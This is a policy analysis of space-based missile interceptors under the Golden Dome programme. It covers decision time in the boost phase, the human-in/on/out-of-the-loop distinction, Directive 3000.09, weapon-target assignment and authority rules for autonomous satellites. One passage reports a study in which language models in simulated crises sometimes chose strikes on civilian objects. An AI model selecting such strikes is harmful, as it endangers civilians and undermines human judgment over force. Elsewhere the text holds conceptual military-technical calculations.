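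An interceptor that leaves at 45 seconds can cover this distance at an average of 3.9 kilometres a second. If someone first takes 30 seconds to think, the interceptor has 100 seconds left and must average 5.1 kilometres a second. Its top speed must be higher than the average because it has to accelerate. Wright assumes an acceleration of 15 times that of gravity and finds that the interceptor must gain 4.4 kilometres a second in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

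A faster interceptor needs a heavier rocket, because the rocket must also carry the fuel that it will burn later. In this example, each satellite and its interceptor together weigh 855 kilograms if the system fires at once and 2,490 kilograms if it allows 30 seconds for a decision. Adding fuel could not extend the pause indefinitely. At Wright's acceleration, an interceptor whose engine never stopped would still need about 83 seconds to cover 510 kilometres, so the longest possible pause is about 47 seconds.

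Grouping satellites can leave less time for a decision. Brilliant Swarms, a system proposed by the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton, would place satellites in groups of five so that several interceptors could meet several missiles. With 2,000 satellites, this leaves wider gaps between the groups, and an interceptor might have to fly 955 kilometres. After a 30-second pause it could not arrive in time, because accelerating throughout the remaining 100 seconds would take it only 735 kilometres. Wright calculates that the kill vehicle alone would weigh 95 kilograms once fuelled, more than the 40 to 80 kilograms Booz Allen had described for each satellite.

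The American Physical Society says the 30 seconds could be used to check whether the rocket is an intercontinental missile, another kind of missile or a deception, to identify its type and path better, and to resolve doubts about how well the defence itself is working. The delay also improves the data. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile travels less than ten kilometres, which reveals little about its destination. By 75 seconds it has gone about 70 kilometres and dropped its first stage, and this confirms which kind of fuel it uses. A computer making the decision alone would also benefit from much of this wait.

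### How many more satellites 30 seconds require

The defence could put more interceptors in orbit instead of building heavier ones. In a simplified calculation, the distance an interceptor can cover at a fixed speed is proportional to its flight time. The area it can guard is proportional to the square of that distance, so the number of interceptors needed is inversely proportional to the square of the flight time. If 30 seconds spent deciding cuts the flight time from 130 to 100 seconds, the defence needs about 69 percent more interceptors, because (130/100)² is 1.69.

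This is too favourable to the defence, because it ignores the time spent accelerating and the 100-kilometre descent. If Wright's equations are used to include both, a defence with 4.4-kilometre-a-second interceptors needs about 90 percent more satellites. Wright's tables instead keep the number of satellites fixed and increase their mass by about 190 percent. Adding satellites would therefore put less total mass in orbit than making them heavier, but it would still nearly double the total.

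The American Physical Society's estimates for this kind of missile are higher still. To have one interceptor within reach of a single Hwasong-18, North Korea's solid-fuel missile, the defence would need at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit if it fired almost automatically and 3,600 if it allowed 30 seconds for a decision. Against ten missiles launched together, those numbers rise to about 16,000 and 36,000. The defence would need even more if some interceptors failed or if it also had to protect Alaska and some northern cities.

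*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) uses a simpler model to estimate the size of the defences needed against several kinds of missile. Its "release time" runs from the launch of the missile to the launch of the interceptor, so it includes detection and tracking as well as any deliberation. The shortest release time it considers is 15 seconds, half the time that Wright allows for detection alone. The table compares the two studies' estimates for interceptors with a speed of 4 kilometres a second.

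| Missile | Number launched | Flight time available to the earliest shot | Interceptors needed | Needed if the shot comes 30 seconds later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Sarmat, liquid fuel (Lair and colleagues) | 34 | 330 s | 2,420 | 2,906 | 20% |
| North Korean Hwasong-15, liquid fuel (American Physical Society) | 4 | 220 s | 1,600 | 2,200 | 38% |
| Chinese silo missile, solid fuel (Lair and colleagues) | 110 | 175 s | 22,985 | 33,007 | 44% |
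| North Korean Hwasong-18, solid fuel (American Physical Society) | 1 | 120 s | 1,600 | 3,600 | 125% |
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile (Lair and colleagues) | 4 | 85 s | 3,830 | 9,141 | 139% |

The totals in different rows are not comparable because they depend on different assumptions. For example, Lair and colleagues allow an extra 100 seconds after burnout for Sarmat, by which time the missile may have released some warheads. The last column is more informative because it shows that a pause to think does fairly little harm against a slow-burning missile but great harm against a fast-burning one. The attacker chooses which to build. According to studies that Wright cites, designers could make long-range missiles burn out in less than a minute. A shot fired at 45 seconds would then have almost no time to reach the missile before burnout, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

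A more recent conference abstract, *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026), gives slightly larger numbers. It estimates that a system with 30 seconds to assess the launch would need 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 for ten. Lamb adds that a missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds. He thinks such a system would need so much automation that it would be more likely to fire by mistake.

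These studies are not fully independent. Lamb chaired the American Physical Society's panel, Wright thanks him for discussions, and Lair and colleagues calculate their satellite masses with Wright's equations. But their most important input, the burn time, is well supported. For example, Russia sells a satellite launcher derived from its Topol missile, and published data show that the launcher's motors burn for 186 seconds. Someone more optimistic about interception would have to dispute the detection and tracking times or the weight of the interceptor.

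### Launching before the path is clear

The defence might shorten the 45 seconds before the first shot by launching with a rough aim and correcting it in flight. Booz Allen's presenters appeared to argue in 2025 that AI tracking would allow very early shots. Wright replies that an early shot would be counterproductive even if it were possible, because the interceptor would need more fuel to correct a less accurate aim.

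His equations show how firing earlier, with poorer aim, could make the satellite heavier. An interceptor fired at 30 seconds, as soon as the sensors see the missile, would have 145 seconds to fly. If nothing else changed, the weight of the satellite in the 510-kilometre example would fall from 855 kilograms to about 670. But if the kill vehicle had to be able to change its speed by another kilometre a second to make up for the poor aim, the satellite would weigh about 1,220 kilograms. The extra kilometre a second is a guess for illustration.

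Launching early might also let a person decide while the interceptor was already on its way. An operator who saw at 75 seconds that the "missile" was a rocket carrying a satellite could order the kill vehicle to miss. In theory, the operator would have far more than 30 seconds to decide, perhaps until the last moments of homing. But the human would then be "on the loop", able to veto the attack rather than approve it beforehand, and the veto would work only if the radio link did. An interceptor that has left its satellite cannot go back, so each false start would use up a weapon and open a gap in the defence. An enemy could fire cheap rockets to create such gaps. Other governments might also see an American weapon accelerating towards their peaceful launch and have no way of knowing that someone intended to call it off.

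Better sensors are a sounder way to gain time. Gregory Canavan, a physicist who helped make the case for orbiting interceptors in 1990, argued in 2003 that a new generation of warning satellites could allow a shot at 30 seconds. The American Physical Society accepts that more sensors and machine learning might speed up tracking, but says nobody has yet quantified the gain. If AI did save 15 seconds, designers would have to choose between giving a person more time to decide and making the interceptor lighter.

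### Threats to satellites

A threat to a satellite can develop slowly or very fast, though both kinds are called an "attack." The times below are simple estimates from illustrative distances and speeds, and a real case could differ a good deal.

| Threat | Approximate time to arrive |
|---|---|
| Satellite in geostationary orbit drifting one degree a day, from 1,000 km away | 33 hours |
| Satellite in the same low orbit closing at 1 metre a second, from 50 km away | 14 hours |
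| Missile from the ground that just climbs to a satellite 500 km up | 6 minutes |
| Interceptor like the one in Wright's example, fired from 510 km away | 2 minutes |
| Projectile fired at 200 metres a second, from 1 km away | 5 seconds |
| Jamming or a laser, after someone switches it on | less than a second |

When a satellite approaches slowly, operators have time to call a specialist, photograph it or ask its owner what it is doing, but its purpose can be hard to work out. *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, describes how a commercial American satellite photographed a suspected Chinese weapon, Shiyan-33, from roughly 50 kilometres away. A satellite at that distance could be starting an inspection or an attack. The head of the company that took the pictures said that knowing a satellite's position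 was no longer enough, and that operators had to recognize changes in its behaviour early. His company sells such imagery, but the point is sound. Software that notices an odd manoeuvre on the first day gives people many more hours than software that only reacts faster at the end.

Operators may not have those hours if the visiting satellite carries a projectile. If they wait for proof of hostility until the satellite is a kilometre away, they have about five seconds, too few for a person to do anything useful. It is better for them to decide, while the satellite is still far off, how close it can come before they move away.

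Wright considers it unlikely that a large satellite could escape a small homing interceptor by manoeuvring. So in the two-minute case, the time left to decide is probably zero or less, even with perfect warning. This case would become more common if states deployed space-based interceptors in large numbers. The American Physical Society warns that such weapons could reach satellites in every orbit, including geostationary orbit. A network built to stop missiles within two minutes would have other countries' satellites in low orbits within about the same range.

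A jamming attack or cyberattack may arrive before anyone knows of it, so the time available for a decision depends on how long the victim can do without the service. A bomber an hour from its target can lose satellite navigation for ten minutes while a crew looks for the cause, but a guided bomb 20 seconds from impact cannot wait for an investigation. Changing to another frequency harms nobody and is easy to undo, so operators lose little by letting software do it at once. Cutting off a ground station that may have been hacked is riskier, since the station may be the only one in contact with a satellite. Retaliation has no such deadline, because the jammer's owner will still be there the next day and a commander gains little by hitting back within a second.

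### Signal delay and the case for autonomy in orbit

The distance between a satellite and its controllers adds very little time to a 30-second decision, though people who want satellites to defend themselves often cite it. Radio signals travel at the speed of light and reach geostationary orbit in about 0.12 seconds, so a question and its answer take about 0.24 seconds. For a satellite 300 kilometres overhead, the one-way delay is a thousandth of a second.

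Signal delays matter for one task, which is steering an interceptor as it closes on an accelerating missile. The American Physical Society's estimates assume that the interceptor responds to what it senses in less than a tenth of a second. If the two are approaching each other at 10 kilometres a second, they come 2.4 kilometres closer during a signal's round trip to geostationary orbit. Nobody could steer the interceptor through such a link, so it has to guide itself, but this does not settle whether a person can approve the shot beforehand.

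Most of the delay has other causes. One is tracking, as the boost-phase example shows, and another is gaps in contact with low satellites. A ground station can reach a satellite 300 kilometres up for at most about nine minutes of each orbit, and on many orbits not at all. An operator with a single station could wait hours to send a command that takes a thousandth of a second to arrive. More stations shorten the wait, and relay satellites like those the Pentagon is now launching could nearly eliminate it.

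An enemy will try to break those links, though. Wright notes that interceptors would depend heavily on communication with sensors and with each other, so local jamming could be very disruptive. A satellite that has lost contact must either act on instructions it already has or do nothing. The risk of losing contact is a much better reason for some autonomy than the signal delay imposed by the speed of light.

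Approval also takes time, because an officer must notice the alert, understand it and perhaps reach a superior with the authority to fire. In Wright's 510-kilometre example, even one minute would be too long. If the threat is a satellite drifting closer over 14 hours, an hour of consultation makes very little difference. The former Space Force acquisition official who wanted people out of the loop when satellites come under attack was right about the five-second case, but his rule would also remove people from the 14-hour case.

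### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

Golden Dome is meant to add orbital sensors and weapons to the United States' existing ground-based missiles, radars and command systems. The Pentagon projects a cost of about $185 billion over the first ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The longer period alone does not explain the gap. Most of the CBO's figure comes from the interceptors, which could cost more than $700 billion to build and launch, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克没能全部拿下“金穹”，SpaceX软件方案出局* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

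Even the higher estimate may leave no time for a human decision. The CBO does not state the release time it assumed, but Lair and colleagues tried to reproduce its results and inferred that it was probably about 15 seconds. If they are right, a system that waited for a person to decide would cost more.

The interceptor network does not yet exist (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to prototypes from 12 companies and hopes to hold a first test in 2028. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman completed ground tests in August 2026 (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). Ground tests can show that components work, but not that an interceptor would reach a missile in time.

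China may have gone further. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth in late October 2026, the first publicly known attempt of its kind. Reuters could not establish whether it hit. A hit would show only that one satellite could intercept a missile from the right place at a time its owners had chosen. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, said that China, like the United States, would need thousands of satellites to cover the whole planet because the Earth turns beneath them.

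Under Ronald Reagan, the United States began work on Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors that would orbit inside protective "life jackets" and detect launches with their own sensors. The first phase was to have 4,600 of them. In 1990, Canavan and the physicist Edward Teller judged the idea worth the money, assuming the defence had about 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18 missile and its warheads. Lair and colleagues used data from a satellite launcher based on the same missile and found that its engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. Even if the defence has another 100 seconds before most warheads are released, the total is about 360. If the interceptors are fired 45 seconds after launch, the inverse-square rule implies that assuming 600 seconds instead of 360 would alone make the network about a third of the size it needed to be.

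The Pebbles' hardware also fell short. Advocates assumed that each interceptor would gain 6 kilometres a second, but a 1992 test, which failed, aimed for only 2. The government cancelled the programme in 1993. Clementine, a space probe that reused some of the programme's technology, weighed 424 kilograms with fuel, about ten times the planned weight of a Pebble without its life jacket. The comparison is rough because Clementine had to reach the Moon, but it suggests that the early weight estimates were optimistic.

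Supporters can reply that SpaceX and other companies have made launches far cheaper, and that Starlink shows a company can run a network of the size required. The American Physical Society agrees that cheaper launches could cut the cost of interceptors by a factor of ten or more. Those savings could pay for a denser network, which would shorten each interceptor's flight and could give a person more seconds to decide. But the panel estimates that an attacker could add one missile for about $20 million and force the defence to spend roughly a thousand times as much. Even with tenfold savings, the defence would still spend about a hundred times as much as the attacker. Satellites in such low orbits also last only about five years, so the Pentagon would have to replace a fifth of them each year.

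Wright's kill vehicle carries sensors for dim targets, but a weapon designed only for the boost phase could do without these sensors. Removing them would save about three of the vehicle's 30 kilograms before fuelling and, by his equations, make the whole satellite about a tenth lighter. This saving is much too small to reach Booz Allen's 80 kilograms.

Wright argues that a satellite defence with partial coverage amounts to none, since an enemy can track the satellites and launch through a gap. This is convincing for a planned attack by a state with good tracking. It is weaker for an accidental launch, or for a government that fears losing its missiles within minutes and cannot wait for a gap. A thin network might stop one missile in such a case. Whether that would justify the cost and the alarm in Moscow and Beijing is a political judgment.

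Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Pentagon dropped SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the group developing software to control the armed satellites because they did not meet the required standard in the first evaluation. SpaceX is still competing for the hardware. Booz Allen and Firefly Aerospace lost their places in a separate group working on how to launch an interceptor from a spacecraft. Any pause for a human decision would have to be built into the control software. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in March that command and control would be its "secret sauce", but he has given so few details that outsiders cannot tell whether the design allows for such a pause.

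## What it means for a human to control a weapon decision

Armed forces usually describe human control of a weapon with three labels. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a human on the loop can only stop a system that otherwise acts by itself. When humans are out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in the individual case.

The easiest way to tell whether a human is in, on or out of the loop is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a ship's software has tracked an incoming missile and the officer at the console has fainted. With a human in the loop, the ship doesn't fire, because each shot needs approval. With a human on the loop, it fires, because nobody intervenes to stop it. With a human out of the loop, it would have fired whatever the officer did. Losing a radio link has the same effect as the officer fainting. If an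 enemy jams an armed satellite that needs approval for each shot, the satellite can't fire. If the satellite needs only supervision, jamming leaves it with no human control, unless its designers made it hold fire when it loses contact.

Labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe one step in a weapon's use, not the whole weapon. In the American ground-based missile defence, a human is in the loop for the launch, which soldiers approve, but out of the loop when the kill vehicle then picks out the warhead from the decoys by itself.

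### Approval without understanding, control without approval

If one officer had to approve every targeting recommendation at Maven's claimed capacity, that officer would have 3.6 seconds for each. The officer would still be in the loop by definition, but would have time only to read a label and press a button, not to find out whether a truck was a decoy or who was standing beside it.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how a person's role in a decision can shrink while their formal authority stays the same. At first, software finds patterns and a person decides. Then the software begins to filter and rank the options before the person sees them, so the person becomes more of a supervisor. With still more autonomy, people have most of their influence earlier, when they design and authorize the system, and it becomes harder to say who was responsible for a particular attack.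 Annett and Giordano say this shift has "measurable cognitive effects" but report no measurements, so their essay describes a danger without showing how often it occurs.

Human control also depends on what the software does. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separates tools that collect and display information from tools that propose courses of action, because a proposal influences the choice before anyone approves it. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three language models, and all three sometimes selected strikes on civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. But the gap suggests that the options an officer is given to approve could differ considerably depending on which model the armed forces bought.

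A person can also control an attack without approving it at the time. With advance authorization, a captain might set the ship's gun to fire automatically for the next two hours at anything within five kilometres that is flying towards the ship at more than 200 metres a second. The captain knows what is nearby, can predict almost everything that would meet those conditions, and can switch the gun off. The captain therefore has far more control than the officer with 3.6 seconds, although only the officer is "in the loop".

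Four questions help us judge how much control a person has over a weapon decision: what they knew when they gave permission, how much the situation could change afterwards, what the permission covered, and whether anyone could still withdraw it.

### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Many governments and campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that no treaty defines. They generally mean that someone understands what the weapon is likely to do in the place where it will operate, can limit or stop it, and can answer for the result. The captain would probably meet this standard, but the officer with 3.6 seconds would not.

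The United States uses a different standard from "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Control" suggests that a person can still direct the weapon while it operates, but an officer can exercise judgment a month earlier by deciding where and when to use it. "Meaningful" also implies a minimum, whereas the "appropriate" level can vary with the weapon, and the Pentagon might consider a very low level appropriate for some weapons.

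The sentence in the American directive is also about design. It requires that weapons allow people to exercise judgment, but it does not require an operator to judge each attack. Annett and Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in all engagements, which goes further than the text. The directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human intervention, and that procedure would be unnecessary if every engagement required a person.

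There is a good argument for flexible wording. A gun defending a ship from a salvo and a bomber over a city need different amounts of supervision, and requiring a person to approve each shot from the gun could get the ship sunk. But the Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate, so an outsider can hardly show that it has broken its own rule. "Meaningful" is no more exact until someone sets tests for it. The directive does set some tests for its own phrase, and they are stricter than the phrase suggests.

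### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. According to Breaking Defense, the January 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits. Breaking Defense had earlier reported that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* quotes a definition under which a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot chose, attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that its operators can stop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse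 these terms. The word "select" is also becoming harder to apply because software now finds and ranks the targets from which an operator picks.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets requires both reviews again. Someone will have to decide how much retraining of machine-learning software counts as a substantial change.

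The directive also requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do certain supervised defences that fire at objects, not people, to stop sudden or massed attacks. These defences may protect bases with personnel, crewed vehicles and ships, or remotely piloted and autonomous craft. The exemption for them makes sense where time is short and a crew can see that something has gone wrong. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt, even if nobody supervises them.

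These exemptions give some odd results in space. A battery that guards an airbase fits them easily, but orbiting interceptors that protect a whole country by destroying missiles over another one are hard to describe as "local defense", so an automatic mode for them would seem to need both reviews. An armed satellite that defends itself might be exempt as an autonomous craft, but only while an operator supervises it. A satellite that automatically jams another could escape senior review altogether, even if a nuclear power relied on its target for warning.

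### What the directive leaves out

The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. An unarmed American satellite could therefore approach a Chinese one autonomously without coming under the directive. The directive also doesn't cover a decision-support system such as Maven, as long as the Pentagon doesn't treat the software as part of a weapon.

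CSIS wants to close this last gap. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands many drones, and that the definition should cover any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is convincing for software that sends targets straight to weapons, because a review of each drone model would miss the mistakes of a program that assigns targets to 500 drones. But CSIS also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which could include programs that schedule fuel deliveries and leave reviewers little time for software that selects targets.

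Rules on AI weapons also need people to apply them. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, which the Pentagon restated in a 2021 memo on responsible AI. In October 2026 GAO reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten said their requirements did not match the memo, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the staffing figure applies to the whole department.

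### The revision ordered in 2026

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest revision. On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest known.

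The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. It adds that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That can be true even if future wars require completely autonomous systems, because the official was describing the present and the Pentagon decides which decisions are critical.

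In his order, the president asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Human judgment about the use of force is a separate requirement, because a weapon could obey every rule a general had approved and still attack something no person had considered. If the new text kept the first requirement but weakened the second, it would change American policy significantly.

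The Pentagon is creating a command for autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operations. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Senior officials will have to review each new type twice unless it is exempt. These reviews could become a bottleneck, and the command would have good reason to want it removed.

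### Golden Dome's adjustable control

On 14 September 2026 General Guetlein said that control of Golden Dome could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who work in the industry and support the programme, compare this arrangement to a slider and object that someone has to move it. That leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated and which shots the system may then take alone. It also leaves open what should happen if a track could be either a launch or debris, or if an enemy has learned what moves the slider.

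Switching a weapon system to automatic is a larger decision than approving any single shot. A general who does so for ten minutes may be authorizing hundreds of shots at objects nobody has seen yet. Software could make the switch instead, for example when it counts more than 20 launches. But an enemy who knew the threshold could fire 21 cheap rockets to trigger the automatic mode, or only 19 real missiles to keep the crews approving each shot by hand.

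A surprise attack comes when the defender believes it is at peace. A boost-phase shot leaves at most tens of seconds for a human decision, so under the peacetime setting a crew would have to be ready to approve it that quickly, or the first missiles would get past the orbiting interceptors. Commanders could avoid this by moving the slider toward automatic operation early in a crisis. The system would then be at its most automatic while both sides were moving forces and looking for signs of attack, when a mistaken shot could do the most harm.

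The reply to the objection is that no chain of command can judge thousands of tracks one at a time. Suppose the defence has five minutes to judge 1,000 tracks. One person would have 0.3 seconds for each. A hundred crews could divide the tracks and have 30 seconds for each, but they would share the same interceptors, so two crews might fire at one missile while another missile got through.

This reply works against a demand that people approve every shot in a massive attack, but it doesn't settle who moves the slider. Gopalaswamy and Dant accept both points. The reply is also weak for small attacks. According to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, Guetlein has said that Golden Dome's first stage, due by 2028, will focus on "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", with the full version to follow by 2035. If a small state fires four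 missiles, a crew can consider each one during the long coasting phase. In an attack that small, only the shortage of time in the boost phase would justify automation.

Only an interceptor's final steering has to happen in roughly milliseconds; the decision to launch it can take longer. Some officials still treat every step as one problem of speed. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Mark Piper, a NORAD general, wants an automated network that can respond in milliseconds.

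Gopalaswamy and Dant also claim that the government has bought sensors and interceptors but not yet "the decision". This is somewhat overstated, because the first large Golden Dome tests focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). But testing whether software sends a target to the right interceptor doesn't determine who may switch that software to automatic.

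### How software divides interceptors among missiles

The general who leads the Army's missile defence command describes the aim as "any sensor, best shooter". Somebody has to define "best". Operations researchers call the task weapon-target assignment, and the standard version looks for the plan with the smallest expected loss:

minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ), with Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for each interceptor i

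Vⱼ is the value of whatever missile j would destroy, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor i hits missile j. The term xᵢⱼ is 1 if interceptor i fires at missile j and 0 otherwise. A missile survives one shot with probability 1 − p, so if the shots succeed or fail independently, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that it survives every shot fired at it. Multiplying by V gives the expected loss from that missile, and the formula adds these losses across all missiles. The final condition means that each interceptor can fire only once.

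Suppose three missiles are heading for a city, a command centre and a town, which planners have valued at 100, 50 and 40. The defence has two interceptors. Interceptor A has an 80 percent chance of hitting the missile aimed at the city and a 50 percent chance of hitting either of the others. Interceptor B has a 60 percent chance against the missile aimed at the city, 70 percent against the one aimed at the command centre and 80 percent against the one aimed at the town.

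If A fires at the city's missile and B at the command centre's, the expected loss is 100 × 0.2 for the city, 50 × 0.3 for the command centre and all 40 for the town, or 75 in total. There are nine ways to use both interceptors, and the table shows the three that matter.

| Assignment | Expected loss, original values | Town raised to 45 | City raised to 400, town at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at the city's missile, B at the command centre's | **75** | 80 | 135 |
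| A at the city's missile, B at the town's | 78 | **79** | 138 |
| A and B both at the city's missile | 98 | 103 | **122** |

With the original values, no interceptor defends the town. If a planner raises the town's value from 40 to 45, interceptor B switches from the command centre's missile to the town's, because it is better at hitting that one. The command centre then has no defence, even though the planner still values it more than the town. If the planner instead raises the city's value to 400, both interceptors defend the city, and neither defends the town or the command centre.

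The arithmetic is correct every time. An operator who saw the second plan with ten seconds left could approve or reject it, but could hardly reconsider how much a town is worth compared with a command centre. The planner who typed 45 had already made that choice, perhaps without noticing that 43 would have given a different result. A high value for the command centre may be defensible if losing it would leave several cities open to a second attack. Political leaders can debate that in peacetime, without time pressure, which is a good reason for them to see the values rather than leave them to engineers.

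The formula counts only what the missiles would destroy, so it assigns no penalty to shooting down a peaceful rocket by mistake. Designers have to add such a penalty or a rule against firing at doubtful tracks, and the size of the penalty is another moral choice. In the boost phase, the missile's destination is still unclear when the interceptor has to launch, so the software could not choose between the city and the town. It would have to assign values by launch site or missile type instead.

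People could not calculate the best way to assign interceptors to missiles during a large attack. With 20 interceptors and 30 missiles, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ ways to assign every interceptor, so even computers must use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying them all. This supports leaving the assignment to software once people have set the values and the conditions for firing.

### Permission given in advance: a siren, a ship and a satellite

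Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's civil-defence warnings as a model for Golden Dome. A radar detection can trigger a warning within seconds without anyone approving it, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Advance authorization suits these warnings especially well because a false alarm does less harm than a missed or late one, which can kill people. A false alarm sends people to a shelter temporarily, though it may make them slower to respond next time.

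However, the comparison with orbiting weapons is weak. A siren destroys nothing, and nobody has thousands of intercontinental launches to rehearse an interceptor against. Writing the rules early is good advice in both cases, but the Israeli rules were safe to automate because they had been rehearsed and mistakes would do little harm.

A ship's automatic defence mode is riskier because it uses force, but it may still be justified. A missile that comes over the horizon 20 kilometres away at 900 metres a second arrives in about 22 seconds, and the crew may need several shots to stop it. The captain can limit the mode to a small area and a short period, and the crew can watch it and switch it off. They also share the danger if it fails. The main risk is that it will shoot at friendly forces. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall an attack in January 2024 on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, where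 a hostile drone arrived as a friendly one was returning. The outpost fired no interceptors, and three soldiers died. An automatic mode might have saved them, or it might have destroyed the friendly drone. A captain who turns on such a mode therefore has to keep friendly aircraft away and turn it off when that is no longer possible.

An armed satellite out of contact lacks almost every condition that helps the captain. Suppose its owner has authorized it to fire a projectile at any satellite that comes within ten kilometres while the radio link is down. An officer may have written this rule months earlier, without knowing which satellites would be nearby. A close approach could be an attack, an inspection or the result of a broken thruster. No crew is watching, and no one can withdraw the permission. A mistake could destroy another country's satellite and scatter debris through its orbit.

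Loss of contact is also a bad trigger, because an ordinary radio fault could coincide with a harmless approach and satisfy the rule. An enemy could even jam the link, steer a satellite close enough to provoke a shot, and then present itself as the victim. Under Directive 3000.09, a satellite that followed this rule would not qualify for the exemption for supervised defences, and its designers would have to show that it could keep its attack within its commander's intentions or stop.

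With much narrower permission, the satellite could still protect itself by changing frequency, closing a shutter over its camera or moving away. Moving uses fuel and might interrupt a service, but operators can usually correct a mistake when contact returns.

### An "authority architecture" for space

The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* proposes that the Space Force settle such permissions in its doctrine. The authority architecture it describes would state what a machine may decide in each situation, on what legal basis, and who in the chain of command is responsible. The article says the Space Force should put thresholds for independent action into its main doctrine document, which dates from April 2025, and that the command that designs its future forces should build the limits into hardware and software from the beginning. It also calls for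 satellites to keep secure records of what they decide while out of contact, so that commanders can examine the decisions later.

The article's opening case is less persuasive. In it, a warning satellite in geostationary orbit has seconds to escape an approaching attacker. The article attributes the lack of human control to a "massive light-time delay", but that delay is only a fraction of a second. Jamming, which the article also mentions, is a much better reason to settle permissions in advance.

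The policy gap is also smaller than the article suggests. The article criticizes space doctrine for not addressing autonomous authority, but Directive 3000.09 already applies to every US service, and an armed satellite that chose its own targets would normally need senior review. The more serious gap is that the directive excludes unarmed satellites. One of these could make a threatening approach, or an evasive move that another country misreads, even though no reviewer had considered when it should be allowed to do so. Doctrine could fill that gap without waiting for the revised directive.

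Building limits in early is sensible because nobody can fit a hardware lock to a satellite that is already in orbit. Records would help commanders find out what went wrong, but only afterwards, which the article calls "deferred accountability". That may be enough when a satellite has only changed course, but it is a poor substitute for control when the satellite has destroyed something.

The proposal's main weakness is that it calls for thresholds but gives none. A usable entry might allow a satellite that has been out of contact for ten minutes to move away from any object due to pass within five kilometres. It could cap the change of speed at two metres a second, forbid any approach to another satellite, expire after a day and name the officer who signed it. These numbers are illustrative, but engineers could build and test such a rule. An entry that let the satellite fire would also need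 a condition that distinguishes an attack from an inspection or a fault, and the article does not provide one.

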